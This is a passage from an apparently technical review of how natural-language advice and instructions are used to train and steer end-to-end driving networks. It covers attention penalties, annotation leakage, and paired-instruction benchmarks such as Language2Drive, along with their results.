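| (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.09 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10) | 0 |

The penalty grows steeply when the network almost ignores a region that the advice makes important. It is much smaller for misplaced attention elsewhere, because each term is weighted by $\alpha^{w}$, which is small in regions the advice leaves in the background. The penalty is therefore better at correcting neglect of a relevant object than reliance on an irrelevant one. If a network puts the same attention on a billboard with or without advice, the two attention maps agree there and the penalty does not correct this.

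The divergence is zero whenever the two maps are the same, so a network could also satisfy the formula in an unhelpful way, by ignoring the sentence. The rest of the loss discourages this only to the extent that moving attention improves the predictions.

Kim and colleagues tested the penalty on the network trained with stimulus-driven advice by replacing every test sentence with the "none" token. The median speed error was 3.55 km/h without the penalty and 3.36 km/h with it. The error had been 3.28 km/h with advice available, so the penalty eliminated about 70% of the increase caused by removing the advice.

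Steering barely improved. When the advice-trained network received no advice, its steering error was 4.01 degrees, or 3.96 with the penalty, slightly worse than the 3.92 of the network that never received advice. Kim and colleagues say the advice-trained network still outperforms the others when it gets no advice, but its median error is lower only for speed.

### Does the advice give away the answer?

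The annotators wrote their sentences after watching the whole clip, including what the driver did. The test then scored the network on how well it predicted the driver's actions. An instruction such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection" describes those actions, so it tells the network part of what it is supposed to predict.

Even stimulus-driven advice, which should be safer because it describes the scene and not the action, can reveal the action. Kim and colleagues give the example "Pedestrians are crossing the street while he is turning," which reveals the turn. The 20 most frequent words in this half of the dataset include "stop", "turn", "left", "right" and "driving". Word counts don't show how common the problem is, because "stop" may belong to "stop sign" and "left" may describe where a pedestrian stands.

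A sentence can also reveal the driver's action without mentioning it. An annotator who has just seen the car brake for a cyclist is likely to mention that cyclist, but may not mention one the driver passed without slowing, so the mention predicts braking. The sentence can also give the network information too early, because it applies to the whole clip. If a pedestrian steps out after 12 seconds, the network has had "there is a pedestrian crossing" since the first frame, when no adviser in the car could have known.

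The controller's design makes this kind of shortcut easy to learn. Some visual channels, such as one that responds to road surface, are active in almost every image. Multiplying them by $u$ passes the sentence to the output layers more or less intact, whatever else is in view. The network could then use the sentence as a new spurious cue, lowering its average error by associating "red" with low speeds without ever connecting the word to a traffic light.

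Leakage does not explain all the results. Goal-oriented advice leaks the most information, yet it made the speed predictions worse. This may be because "stop at the intersection" doesn't specify when to stop, and the error at each tenth of a second depends on the timing. The advice did improve the steering predictions, for which the words "left" and "right" are more informative.

The better reply to the leakage objection is that much of the gain remained without advice at test time. When the test input is the "none" token, no sentence can leak information. The network that never had advice had a speed error of 3.98 km/h. Training with advice still reduced the error to 3.55 km/h, and to 3.36 km/h with the attention penalty, which are 61% and 89% of the full gain of 0.70 km/h. The network evidently learned something from the training sentences that helped it use the images alone.

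It is less certain that the meaning of the advice caused the improvement. The advice-taking network trained on two copies of each clip, one with a sentence and one with the placeholder, and this variation can improve a network regardless of what the sentences mean. The attention penalty could also have helped by making attention steadier rather than by directing it to the right objects. Training another network on sentences shuffled between clips would have distinguished these explanations, but Kim and colleagues report no such control.

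Similar checks would show whether the controller connects words to objects at test time. An experimenter could black out the pedestrian but keep the sentence about them. If the predicted speed stays low, the sentence alone is keeping it low. The experimenter could also leave the images unchanged and give the network a sentence from a different clip.

### What the heat maps leave open

The evidence that advice changes attention consists of selected examples. Kim and colleagues show heat maps in which the network that takes advice puts more weight than the baseline on construction cones or a white car pulling out. For six more scenes, they subtract the map without advice from the map with advice, and the difference tends to be brightest around the object mentioned in the advice, such as a bus pulling off. Without advice, the same network still attended to traffic lights and lanes.

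These pictures show that a sentence can shift attention towards the object it names, but not how often or how far. Kim and colleagues could have measured this by outlining the named object in a few hundred clips and adding up the attention inside the outline, with and without the sentence. Even a reliable shift would not prove that the decision depended on the object.

Speed error is also a poor measure of the problem, because a network could lower its median error by holding a steadier speed on open road and still miss every pedestrian. The upper quartile of the error also fell, from 8.10 to 6.46 km/h, so the gain was not confined to easy frames. Without separate figures for clips with pedestrians, we can't tell whether the network also improved on dangerous frames.

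The experiments also did not test the problem that motivated the work. *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, a Berkeley dissertation that covers this controller, presents advice as a remedy for networks that become brittle and potentially unsafe under distribution shift. The Honda test clips come from the same collection as the training clips, and none of them breaks the link between a misleading cue and the driver's action. The tests were also open-loop, so they could not show whether advice prevents collisions.

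### Later repeats and uses of the dataset

The closest thing to a replication is *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (2020), led by the same researcher. Kim, Moon and colleagues trained a version of the 2019 controller on a different set of American driving videos, BDD-X, and had it predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The sentences were commands about the car's action, so the study tested only goal-oriented language.

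The median distance from the recorded path was 2.11 m with the sentences and 2.22 m for a similar network without them. The upper quartile rose from 4.61 to 4.86 m with the sentences, so the worst predictions did not improve. Adding the car's current speed to the network with sentences reduced the median to 1.35 m, an improvement about seven times as large as the one from the sentences. A network that received speed and one of four fixed commands, entered as codes, also scored 1.35 m, so full sentences had no advantage over the four commands in this test.

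The 2020 paper criticises the earlier method for needing correct human input at test time, and its main proposal is to learn general rules from language during training. It also changes the attention mechanism to compute weights from features already multiplied by the sentence vector, so a sentence can affect attention directly as well as through the memory.

Kim and colleagues also ran a small test of spoken-style advice in the CARLA simulator. Their network, trained on real video, failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed less often when given "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", so the advice helped under a real distribution shift. But a separate module converted each sentence into an action command for the controller, so the car could have stopped without attending to the light.

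Other researchers have mostly used the Honda dataset as a source of text. *GenAD* (2024), a predictive driving model, turned the dataset's advice into paraphrased commands for training. *WiseAD* (2024) used the dataset to evaluate how well a vision-language model answers a fixed question about what the driver should pay attention to. Neither repeats the comparison between driving with and without advice. *Vision and Language* (2026) makes a similar comparison on other data by running a planner called OpenEMMA on each scene with and without a passenger's request, but it again measures distance from a recorded path.

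### Advice in closed loop

Closed-loop tests of the idea, in which the car's own driving determines the outcome, came with larger language models. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a CARLA driver built around a language model with seven billion parameters, which receives camera and laser-scanner data along with a navigation instruction. During dangerous events, it can also receive a "notice" such as "Watch for walkers up front," which is stimulus-driven advice. The notices come from the simulator's record of events, so they don't reveal what an expert driver did.

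With notices, one version of the model hit other vehicles 0.17 times per kilometre instead of 0.33, and ran red lights 0.50 times instead of 0.92. A second version, built on a different language model, improved by similar amounts. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.03 per kilometre to 0.02 in the first version and 0.01 in the second, but they are too rare for these differences to mean much.

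The comparison lists infractions but not the share of each route completed, so some of the gain could come from more hesitant driving. The first version did get stuck slightly more often with notices, at 0.27 times per kilometre against 0.22 without them. Shao and colleagues had removed the notices from 75% of the training clips to limit overcautious driving.

*LANTERN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the sentence more carefully. It runs the same model twice on the same simulated route with the same hazard, once with a warning and once without. It also includes a matching route with no hazard or warning to catch needless braking. There are 120 such sets, 20 for each of six kinds of hazard. A set scores zero if the car collides, breaks a traffic rule, gets stuck or brakes needlessly. Otherwise, it earns up to 100 for progress, safety margins, early reaction and prompt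 recovery. The model is SimLingo, a driving VLA model, tested in its original form and after further training on warnings.

| Model | Warning | Pedestrian emerging | Yielding on a right turn | All six hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 47.0 | 57.5 | 32.2 |
| Original | Yes | 59.0 | 65.6 | 43.1 |
| Trained on warnings | No | 8.0 | 62.5 | 34.6 |
| Trained on warnings | Yes | 88.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 |

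Warnings also reduced the collision rate of the model trained on them from 41.7% to zero on hazard routes, while its rate of needless braking on the matching routes stayed at 1.7%. This is much stronger evidence than the Honda results that a sentence can make a car drive more safely.

In the pedestrian scenes, a large vehicle at the roadside hides the pedestrian when the warning begins, and the warning ends as soon as the front camera has a clear view. The sentence therefore gives the model information the camera can't yet provide, so the gain in these scenes is not evidence that the sentence changes where the network looks. The same model gained only 3.7 points where the hazard was often visible, as with cross traffic on a right turn. The warnings also include the hazard's position in metres, and those for turns add an order to yield, so they mix information about the hazard with instructions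 on how to drive.

Timing matters more in these tests than it could with the Honda clips, where one sentence covered the full 20 seconds. When Liu and colleagues left the warning on for ten seconds too long, the car got stuck on 29.7% of hazard routes, up from 5.8%. Rewording the warnings in ways that did not appear in training lowered the overall score from 75.5 to 57.7, but shifting the stated position by two metres did not change it. This suggests that the model had partly learned to respond to particular phrases. No route includes a warning about a hazard that is absent, so the tests do not show whether the model checks the warning against its visual input.

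The scores without a warning also bear on the strongest result from 2019, that the gain from advice persisted without the advice. In pedestrian scenes without a warning, the original SimLingo scored 47.0, and the version trained on warnings scored 8.0. Training on examples in which a sentence announced the pedestrian apparently made the model worse at reacting when there was no such sentence. The other five kinds of hazard show no such loss, and 20 routes is a small sample. Unlike the Honda controller's training, the training by Liu and colleagues also used no penalty to carry the effect of a warning over to driving without one.

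## Can language used only in training replace an adviser in the car?

An adviser in the car has to notice a pedestrian before mentioning them, which is much of the driver's work. Learner drivers eventually manage without an adviser because they have learned general rules, such as slowing down on a wet road. In 2020, Kim and colleagues tried to teach a driving network such rules by using human language in training, with no advice from a passenger during the drive.

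Their network predicted human drivers' paths better than earlier ones, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from language. In the simulator, the network still needed a human adviser in some scenes. The best evidence that language used only in training can correct a spurious cue comes from classifying bird photographs rather than from driving.

### From observation to command

The system works in three steps. An observation generator takes the last few video frames and writes a sentence about the scene, such as "the road is wet". Another module turns that sentence into an action command, such as "slow down". The controller then combines the command with the image and predicts the car's position at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. With $X$ for the image features and $v$ for the car's current speed, the steps are

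$$o=G(X),\qquad a=R(o),\qquad P=F(X,a,v),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the command and $P$ the predicted path.

The rule module $R$ receives only the sentence and never the image, so anyone can easily inspect its rules by entering a sentence and reading the resulting command. Kim and colleagues can also train $R$ on different data from the rest of the system. A person can still step in during a drive by replacing either the observation or the command with their own words. However, the controller $F$ also receives the image directly, so a good path does not prove that $F$ followed the command.

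The observation generator depends on the controller's attention. For each frame it receives the sum

$$\bar c_t=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_{t,i}\,z_{t,i},$$

where $z_{t,i}$ holds the features of region $i$ after multiplication by the command vector and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the region's attention weight. If the weight on a pedestrian is near zero, the pedestrian almost vanishes from the sum, and the generator has little basis for mentioning them. In training, the same link can help. Sentences about pedestrians are easier to predict when pedestrians get more weight, so learning to write them should pull attention towards pedestrians. Kim and colleagues credit this sharing for part of their improvement.

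The full system also has a new image encoder, built on a network pretrained to label every pixel of street photographs with categories such as road, building and sky. Another pretrained network outlines individual objects, and the encoder replaces the features inside each outline with their average. If a car covers three regions with values of 2, 4 and 9 in some channel, all three become 5. The controller can then attend equally to all parts of the car, and the heat map follows the outlines of objects instead of forming blurred patches.

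### Where the rules come from

The sentences come from BDD-X, a dataset introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) and built from 6,984 American dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos in the role of a driving instructor, marked the start and end of each action, and typed what the driver was doing and why into separate boxes. They described more than 26,000 actions in over 77 hours of driving. The 2020 system treats the "why" as the observation and the "what" as the command.

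The car's rules are regularities in what observers said about particular drives, not rules that someone wrote for it. The 2018 paper notes that such explanations are often rationalisations, because the observer was not the driver. They can also contain spurious cues. For example, the 2020 paper quotes the pair "the car slows down" and "because it is approaching an intersection". A module that learns this as a rule will slow the car at green lights too, which is the same mistake that imitation alone can produce.

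A driver's own commentary might be closer to the real reasons. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduces SAX, a London dataset with audio that drivers recorded as they drove. SAX contains only 9.5 hours of driving, and its processed explanations use a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 in the BDD-X training explanations. BDD-X remains in use, for example in *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations.

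### How much did the rules improve the predicted path?

Kim and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions over the three seconds. The table gives the median of this error, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets. Each row adds a component to the row above.

| Network | Error with speed input (m) | Error without speed input (m) |
|---|---|---|
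| Four discrete commands | 1.35 (0.66–2.76) | 2.28 (0.89–4.56) |
| With learned rules | 0.81 (0.45–1.61) | 2.14 (0.93–4.57) |
| With object-centred encoder | 0.65 (0.46–1.43) | 1.93 (1.03–4.26) |

The learned rules cut the median error by 40% when the network received the car's speed, but by only 6% when it did not. A likely reason is that errors in estimating the speed outweigh all others. An error of one metre per second puts the predicted position off by half a metre after half a second and by three metres at the end, or 1.75 m on average. Once the speed is known, the main uncertainty is whether the driver will change it, and a command such as "stop" reduces that uncertainty.

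The speed reading is also one of the cues that networks trained by imitation misuse, and an open-loop test on ordinary recordings does not penalise them for it. The largest gain therefore appears in the setting where low error is the weakest evidence that the network responds to the right objects.

The networks being compared also differ in more than language. The one in the final row uses an encoder trained on a large collection of labelled street scenes, so the full drop from 1.35 to 0.65 m cannot all be attributed to advice. Kim and colleagues report no network with this encoder but without the learned rules. The drop from 1.35 to 0.81 m is better evidence because both networks use the same basic image encoder, but the network with rules also had thousands of extra labels to learn from. Training another network to predict the same information as codes, with one number for a red light and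 another for a stopped car, would show whether the sentences did anything that other labels could not.

The quality of the generated text is another reason for caution. On BLEU-4, which scores overlap with the annotators' wording out of 100, the commands reached 42.6 but the observations only 11.7. A correct observation can score low if its wording differs from the annotator's. A high score would not prove much either, because a network that writes "the light is red" whenever cars are waiting at an intersection would often match the annotator.

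### Where the attention went

Kim and colleagues added up the controller's attention weights for each category of pixel and compared their full system with Kim and Canny's 2017 network. The full system placed less attention on buildings, sky and vegetation and more on the road, cars, lane markings and pedestrian areas. The older network's top categories were buildings, road and sky, while the new system's were the road, the visible part of the camera car and pedestrian areas.

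This looks like the right kind of change, but we can learn little from it about pedestrians. In the labels the encoder learned, a "pedestrian area" is a type of ground, such as a paved square, not a person. The chart shows the 20 categories the new system attended to most often. They include snow, water and tunnels, but neither people nor traffic lights. Size may partly explain this, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and adds little to a category's total. The high rank of the car's own bodywork is harder to justify, because it gives the system little reason to brake or steer.

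The networks compared also differ in their encoders, and an encoder trained to tell road from sky might shift attention this way without any advice. Kim and colleagues did not mask the newly attended regions to check whether they affected the predicted path.

### The car that had to be told

The CARLA test described earlier had three scenarios: an ordinary red light, a red light in heavy rain, and a stop marking on the road. Without advice, the network failed in the last two.

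The network that failed in the rain was the one with learned rules. It had evidently learned to connect a red light with stopping, because its sample outputs include that pair, but in the rain it didn't observe that the light was red. If a person says "the light is red", the rule module can then produce a command to stop. This doesn't improve the network's vision, so someone would have to speak again at the next wet intersection. To test for a lasting repair, an experimenter could retrain the network on rainy drives with advice and then check whether it stops at other rainy intersections without it.

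The supplement by Kim and colleagues lists a fourth scenario, in which the car should stop for a jaywalker and the advice is "there is a pedestrian crossing". This scenario would have tested the neglect of pedestrians that motivated the earlier work, but the paper's chart of failure rates does not include it.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 people, recruited online, how much they trusted the system on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten of them saw only the car's behaviour. The other ten saw it with attention maps and written explanations, then watched it before and after someone gave it advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car accept advice raised it more. But the people who saw the advice had watched the car fail and then do better, so they may have been rating the better driving. With ten people per group and no reported statistical test, the study can't show whether accepting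 advice itself raised trust.

Trust in the car is also poor evidence that it stopped for the right reason. MIT AeroAstro, the university's aerospace department, describes a later test of CW-Net, a module that explains a driving model's decisions, on a robotaxi on a private track. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations showed that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The model had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and an emergency braking procedure had stopped the car.

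### Using words to mark what matters

Language can also tell a network which parts of each training image to use. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, tested this on image classification, not on driving. Their method, GALS, starts with a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images with captions, produces a map $A_i$ for each training image, with values near 1 where the image matches the phrase and near 0 elsewhere. A separate classifier then learns with the loss

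$$\mathcal L=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\log\hat y_i+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|.$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification error over $m$ images. The second penalizes the classifier for responding to pixels that the phrase does not describe. In it, $dy/dX_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the classifier runs without CLIP or the phrase.

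A driving network trained with the same penalty might rely on a dashboard light. If the phrase is about pedestrians, the light might have $A=0.05$. With a response of 2, its pixels add $2\times0.95=1.9$ to the penalty before scaling. A pedestrian with $A=0.9$ whom the network ignores has a response of zero and adds nothing. The penalty thus discourages reliance on irrelevant objects but does not directly correct neglect of relevant ones. Correcting that neglect is the strength of the attention-matching penalty of 2019.

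Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the harder version, every waterbird in the training images appears on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The test images include mismatched pairs. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, usually waterbirds on land, was 15 points higher with GALS than with the next-best method. When 5% of the training images had mismatched backgrounds, the advantage shrank to about 3 points.

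They then kept the training images and labels, changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape", and scored the classifier on recognising backgrounds. GALS now beat an ordinary classifier by 7 points on the worst combination. Since the training data fit both tasks equally well, the content of the phrases must have helped determine which task the classifier learned. The driving studies of 2019 and 2020 have no comparable control.

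The method would run into difficulties in driving. It requires the misleading feature and the relevant one to occupy different pixels, so it can't deal with a speed reading or with a past action that the network infers from several frames. It also fails when CLIP can't find what the phrase describes, and CLIP does poorly on phrases that combine several objects, such as a person in a blue shirt sitting next to a table. Many traffic situations need descriptions of that kind, because a parked car and a car pulling out may differ only in their relation to the road. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), another image-recognition study, shows attention moving from the road to a street sign after similar training, but it doesn't test a driving controller either.

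In robotics, *Masked IRL* (2025) extends the idea beyond pixels. A language model reads an instruction and marks each number in the robot's state as relevant or irrelevant, and training then penalises the learned reward for depending on the irrelevant ones. In principle this could cover non-visual cues such as a car's speed, but speed is sometimes a good reason to brake, so marking it irrelevant might remove something the controller needs. *CIVIL* uses a person's spoken prompts to mask unneeded detail in a robot's images, and physical markers to show relevant positions. Its robots coped with arrangements outside the training distribution, but the paper warns that a person's errors in giving this guidance could leave the robot with an incomplete or non-causal picture of the task.

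### Editing the training scene with words

Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Anywhere*, tested their method on driving, in closed loop and under distribution shift. They replaced the camera image with features from BLIP-2, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a common space, so that the vector for the word "deer" lies close to the vector for a picture of a deer. Because BLIP-2 normally describes a whole image with a single vector, they limited the influence of distant patches to obtain one vector per patch. They then trained a driving network on these patch vectors to follow lanes and avoid obstacles.

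They tested it in a simulator built from real recordings, under 14 combinations of season, weather, road type and obstacle that differed from the training conditions. A score of 1 means the car drove for about 20 seconds without leaving its lane, hitting something or turning too far from the lane's direction. The table averages the published scores for rural and urban scenes.

| Test scenes | No pretrained features | Pretrained features without language | BLIP-2 features |
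|---|---|---|---|
| Rural (8) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Urban (6) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All (14) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Pretraining made a large difference, but the connection to language added almost nothing on average. It improved driving on rural roads and worsened it in the city. In a test with a real car on a rural track, the network with BLIP-2 features needed no interventions for lane-keeping and failed at 1 of 50 obstacles, while a network trained from scratch failed at 46. This test can't separate the effect of language from that of pretraining, because Wang and colleagues did not run the pretrained network without language on the car.

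Language was more useful for finding a fault. Wang and colleagues replaced the patch vectors with the vectors of matching words and watched how the car drove. The car scored 0.27 when only "car", "road", "tree" and "sky" were available, and 0.54 when "dark" and a combined "car and road" were added. The word "dark" revealed that the network was using a simulator artifact. When the car strayed far from the middle of its lane, the simulator had nothing to draw in part of the image and left it black, and the network used the black pixels to steer back. Real roads don't provide this signal. Because the experiment added both concepts together, the increase does not measure how much the network relied on darkness alone.

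Wang and colleagues also used words to change the training data. A language model suggested objects that might appear near a road, and the training procedure randomly replaced patches resembling "tree" or "dark" with the vectors for those objects. This makes trees and darkness less reliable cues without requiring new video. Performance rose by 5.47% overall and by up to 14.44% in individual conditions, but fell by 2.49% and 5.09% in the rural night scenes. They suggest that replacing "dark" patches is especially error-prone when most of the image is dark.

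### Language as a teacher for newer driving models

Large language models made it possible to train a driving policy with much richer text, then remove the text, or even the language model, before driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of DiMA, which transfers knowledge from a language model to a vision-based planner that can then drive without it. The survey warns against confusing this use of language in training with reasoning in words during the drive or explaining a decision afterwards.

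The results for driving are mixed. *Less is More* (2025) describes a driving model that was trained with written instructions and always tested with the instruction field empty. Adding general descriptions of the scene barely affected performance. The paper suggests that the recorded paths already contained the necessary guidance and that the model gave more weight to visual input. This result is unsurprising on test scenes that resemble the training data, because the benefit of a rule about what matters can appear only where the usual correlations fail.

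Training on more specific text may have a larger effect. *AUGUstus* (2026) presents a VLA model that learns to describe the important objects around the car and where each is likely to move. In the paper's attention maps, the version trained without this text concentrates on the car ahead, while the version trained with it also attends to neighbouring vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The maps are only examples, and without a masking test they don't show whether the planned path depends on the cyclists. A network might also learn as much from the same object positions and predicted movements in numerical form.

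*Orion-Lite* (2026) offers stronger evidence about driving itself. It trains a smaller, vision-only model to reproduce the internal features of ORION, a large VLA model, and to match recorded paths. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the small model had a driving score of 80.6, higher than ORION's. A car can therefore drive well in complex simulated traffic without carrying a language model. But the language model's knowledge cannot fully explain the result, since the small model outscored ORION, and the paper concludes that vision-only designs have untapped potential.

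## Do current language-driven models do what the instruction says?

A VLA model runs a language model in the car, so a person can give it instructions while it drives. These instructions can correct a mistake only if they change what the car does. Suppose a model slows down for every intersection, even an empty one with a green light. Telling it "the light is green, keep going" doesn't help if it plans the same path anyway. So before asking whether language ties a model's decisions to the right objects, researchers need to know whether the model follows instructions at all.

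In the most direct test so far, current models received two opposite instructions in the same scene. They almost never carried out both, but they also seldom carried out either one, so the low rate of following both is harder to interpret than it first appears.

### From words to a planned path

LMDrive, SimLingo and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models differ in size and sensors but share a basic design. Each converts images and words into tokens, the vectors a language model processes, and puts them into one sequence. The model then outputs the driving path at the end of that sequence.

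In LMDrive, a vision encoder merges four camera views and laser-scanner data into about 400 tokens per frame. Carrying out one instruction can take hundreds of frames, so a small network condenses each frame to four tokens. The language model processes these with the instruction, and another small network turns its output into a series of future positions and a flag for whether the instruction is complete. Two conventional feedback controllers then compute the steering, throttle and brake. Shao and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the language model while training the system on instructions, so the small connecting networks had to learn how an instruction such as "turn left" should affect the path.

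SimLingo uses only a front camera. It inserts 512 image tokens into a text prompt that also contains the car's speed, a task, and either the next two target points or a command such as "turn left". Its language model, with half a billion parameters, first writes a short comment on what the car should do and why. It then outputs two sets of points in a single step. Points one metre apart determine the steering, and points a quarter of a second apart determine the speed.

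NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It arranges everything in the order

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,],$$

where Reason is a written rationale, $\tau$ is the planned path for about the next six seconds, and each part depends on all the parts before it. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason produces the rationale and the path as tokens, and a separate decoder converts the path tokens into a smooth path that a car can physically follow. A user's command can join the inputs, but it doesn't appear in the formula because the model can also drive without one.

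In all these designs, a word in the instruction can influence every later token, including those that determine the path. But the design doesn't guarantee this influence, which depends on how much the instruction helps the model fit the training data.

### Why a model can learn to ignore the instruction

Shao and colleagues added the instructions to LMDrive's training data after recording the driving. An expert program drove through CARLA, and they cut the recordings into about 64,000 clips and labelled each with an instruction that matched what the car did. If the car turned left during a clip, the label might be "Hang a left at the next crossroads".

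*SimLingo* points out that when an instruction describes what the expert did anyway, a model can often infer the action from the image without using the instruction. For example, if the images and the car's motion revealed the manoeuvre in 970 of 1,000 clips, because the car was already in a turning lane or already braking, a model that ignored every instruction would go wrong on at most 30 clips. Networks trained by imitation neglect pedestrians for the same reason.

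Some instructions carry information that the image lacks, such as which way the passenger wants to go at an ordinary junction. In its own tests, LMDrive received directions only in words, and a run ended if the car strayed too far from the route. The best version completed 46.5% of the distance on routes longer than 500 metres and 77.9% on routes shorter than 150 metres, so it probably follows at least some instructions to turn.

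To make the instruction necessary for predicting the path, SimLingo paired each scene with several instructions, each with its own correct path. It took a recorded moment in CARLA, calculated how the car would move if it changed lanes, sped up or headed for a traffic cone, and replayed the other road users' recorded movements. The car never carried out these manoeuvres, so the data could safely include dangerous ones. Half of SimLingo's training examples were of this kind, called Action Dreaming.

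In an open-loop test on a town held out from this training, SimLingo's predicted path matched the instruction 72.96% of the time. A version trained only on CARLA's standard commands succeeded about a quarter of the time (the paper's text gives 28.22%, but the results in its table average 24.52%), and on only 3.23% of lane changes. Training data can therefore strongly affect whether instructions change the predicted path, but this test did not check whether the car could follow that path.

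### The same scene with opposite instructions

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions in closed loop and in pairs. Each pair consists of two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions for the same scene, such as turning left at an intersection and going straight through it. The model drives the scene once with each instruction, and both runs start with the same map, road users, recent history, random seed and inputs other than the instruction.

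Testing a model with a single instruction can't show whether it follows instructions. If a car always turns left at a certain intersection, it will satisfy a passenger who asks for a left turn. The passenger would have to ask for something else, such as going straight, to find out that their words had no effect.

The main test uses 64 pairs in CARLA, some of them on new maps that include a port and an underground car park. There are 16 pairs for each of four kinds of task:

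- a single manoeuvre, such as a turn or a lane change
- a rule to keep for a stretch of road, such as a speed range or staying behind a truck
- a named destination, such as a street or a parking space
- a sequence or condition, such as visiting one parking space before another

Each instruction comes in three wordings, so every model drives 384 runs, in 192 pairs. A program judges success from the car's movements. For "Park in space B204", the whole car must normally be inside the space, within 15 degrees of the right heading and almost motionless for three seconds. A run also fails if the car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, or if its movements satisfy the opposite instruction.

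### Scoring single instructions and pairs

Let $s_{i,0}$ and $s_{i,1}$ be 1 if the model succeeds on the two instructions of pair $i$, and 0 if it fails. With $N$ pairs, You and colleagues' score for single instructions, the Strict Instruction Success Rate (SISR), and their score for pairs, Counterfactual Paired Success (CFPS), are

$$\text{SISR}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{i,0}+s_{i,1}}{2},\qquad \text{CFPS}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,0}\,s_{i,1}.$$

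Suppose a model is tested on ten pairs of instructions and succeeds on both instructions in two pairs, on one in six, and on neither in two. It has $4+6=10$ successes in 20 runs, so its SISR is 50. Its CFPS is 20 because it succeeds on both instructions in only two of the ten pairs. Six of the ten successful runs, or 60%, come from pairs in which the other run failed.

The next table compares this model with three hypothetical ones on left-or-straight pairs. All of them can complete whichever manoeuvre they attempt.

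| Behaviour | SISR | CFPS |
|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 50 | 20 |
| Always turns left | 50 | 0 |
| Ignores the instruction and picks at random | 50 | 25 |
| Always follows the instruction | 100 | 100 |

The single score can't distinguish the first three. The pair score exposes the car that always turns left, but a car that chooses at random still completes a quarter of its pairs. Using the same random seed for both runs should prevent this, because the car would then make the same choice twice. You et al. warn that a shared seed doesn't always do this in practice, so a few successful pairs don't prove that a model follows instructions.

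### How the models did

You et al. tested six main models in CARLA. They also tested eight models on 30 pairs in scenes that a simulator reconstructed from real recordings. Most of these pairs were about keeping to a speed range or a lane. They could not test LMDrive in these scenes because it needs laser-scanner data.

| Model | CARLA, SISR | CARLA, CFPS | Reconstructed, SISR | Reconstructed, CFPS |
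|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24 | 0 | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07 | 1.04 | 11.67 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 7.81 | 1.04 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OneVL | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | – | – | 13.33 | 0 |
| AutoVLA | – | – | 1.67 | 0 |
| ReCogDrive | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In CARLA, 118 of 2,304 runs succeeded, and 110 of those (93.2%) had no successful counterpart. The four pairs in which both runs succeeded came from SimLingo, which turned left and went straight as requested at two junctions, and Alpamayo 1.5, which in one scene both overtook and stayed behind the same slow vehicle. In the reconstructed scenes, the only such pair was SimLingo's, for driving at 3–7 km/h and at 8–12 km/h.

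Scores varied with the kind of task. The next table gives the single-instruction scores for the three best models in CARLA.

| Task | LMDrive | Alpamayo 1.5 | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single manoeuvre | 13.54 | 3.12 | 13.54 |
| Rule for a stretch of road | 22.92 | 16.67 | 12.50 |
| Named destination | 6.25 | 12.50 | 4.17 |
| Sequence or condition | 6.25 | 0 | 1.04 |

LMDrive and Alpamayo 1.5 did better at following a rule than at performing a single manoeuvre. Some rules require what a car might do anyway, such as staying in its lane. That default behaviour would help with one instruction of the pair but not the other. In the last category, all seven successes came from tasks that required the car to maintain a condition until some event. The six models failed all 504 attempts at visiting places in order, choosing a space depending on whether another was occupied, or returning to a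 remembered place.

### Safe driving with no completed pairs

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the largest gap between driving well and following instructions. In the reconstructed scenes, it never collided or left the road in 60 runs, a safety score of 100%. It also scored 97.17 for driving but completed none of the pairs.

This driving score, which is different from the CARLA score explained earlier, measures how far the car advances along a reference path. The car counts as on the path if it is within five metres of it, and a neighbouring lane is usually closer than that. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was told to stay in its lane in one run and to move to the left lane in the other. It failed to change lanes but scored 100 for driving in both runs.

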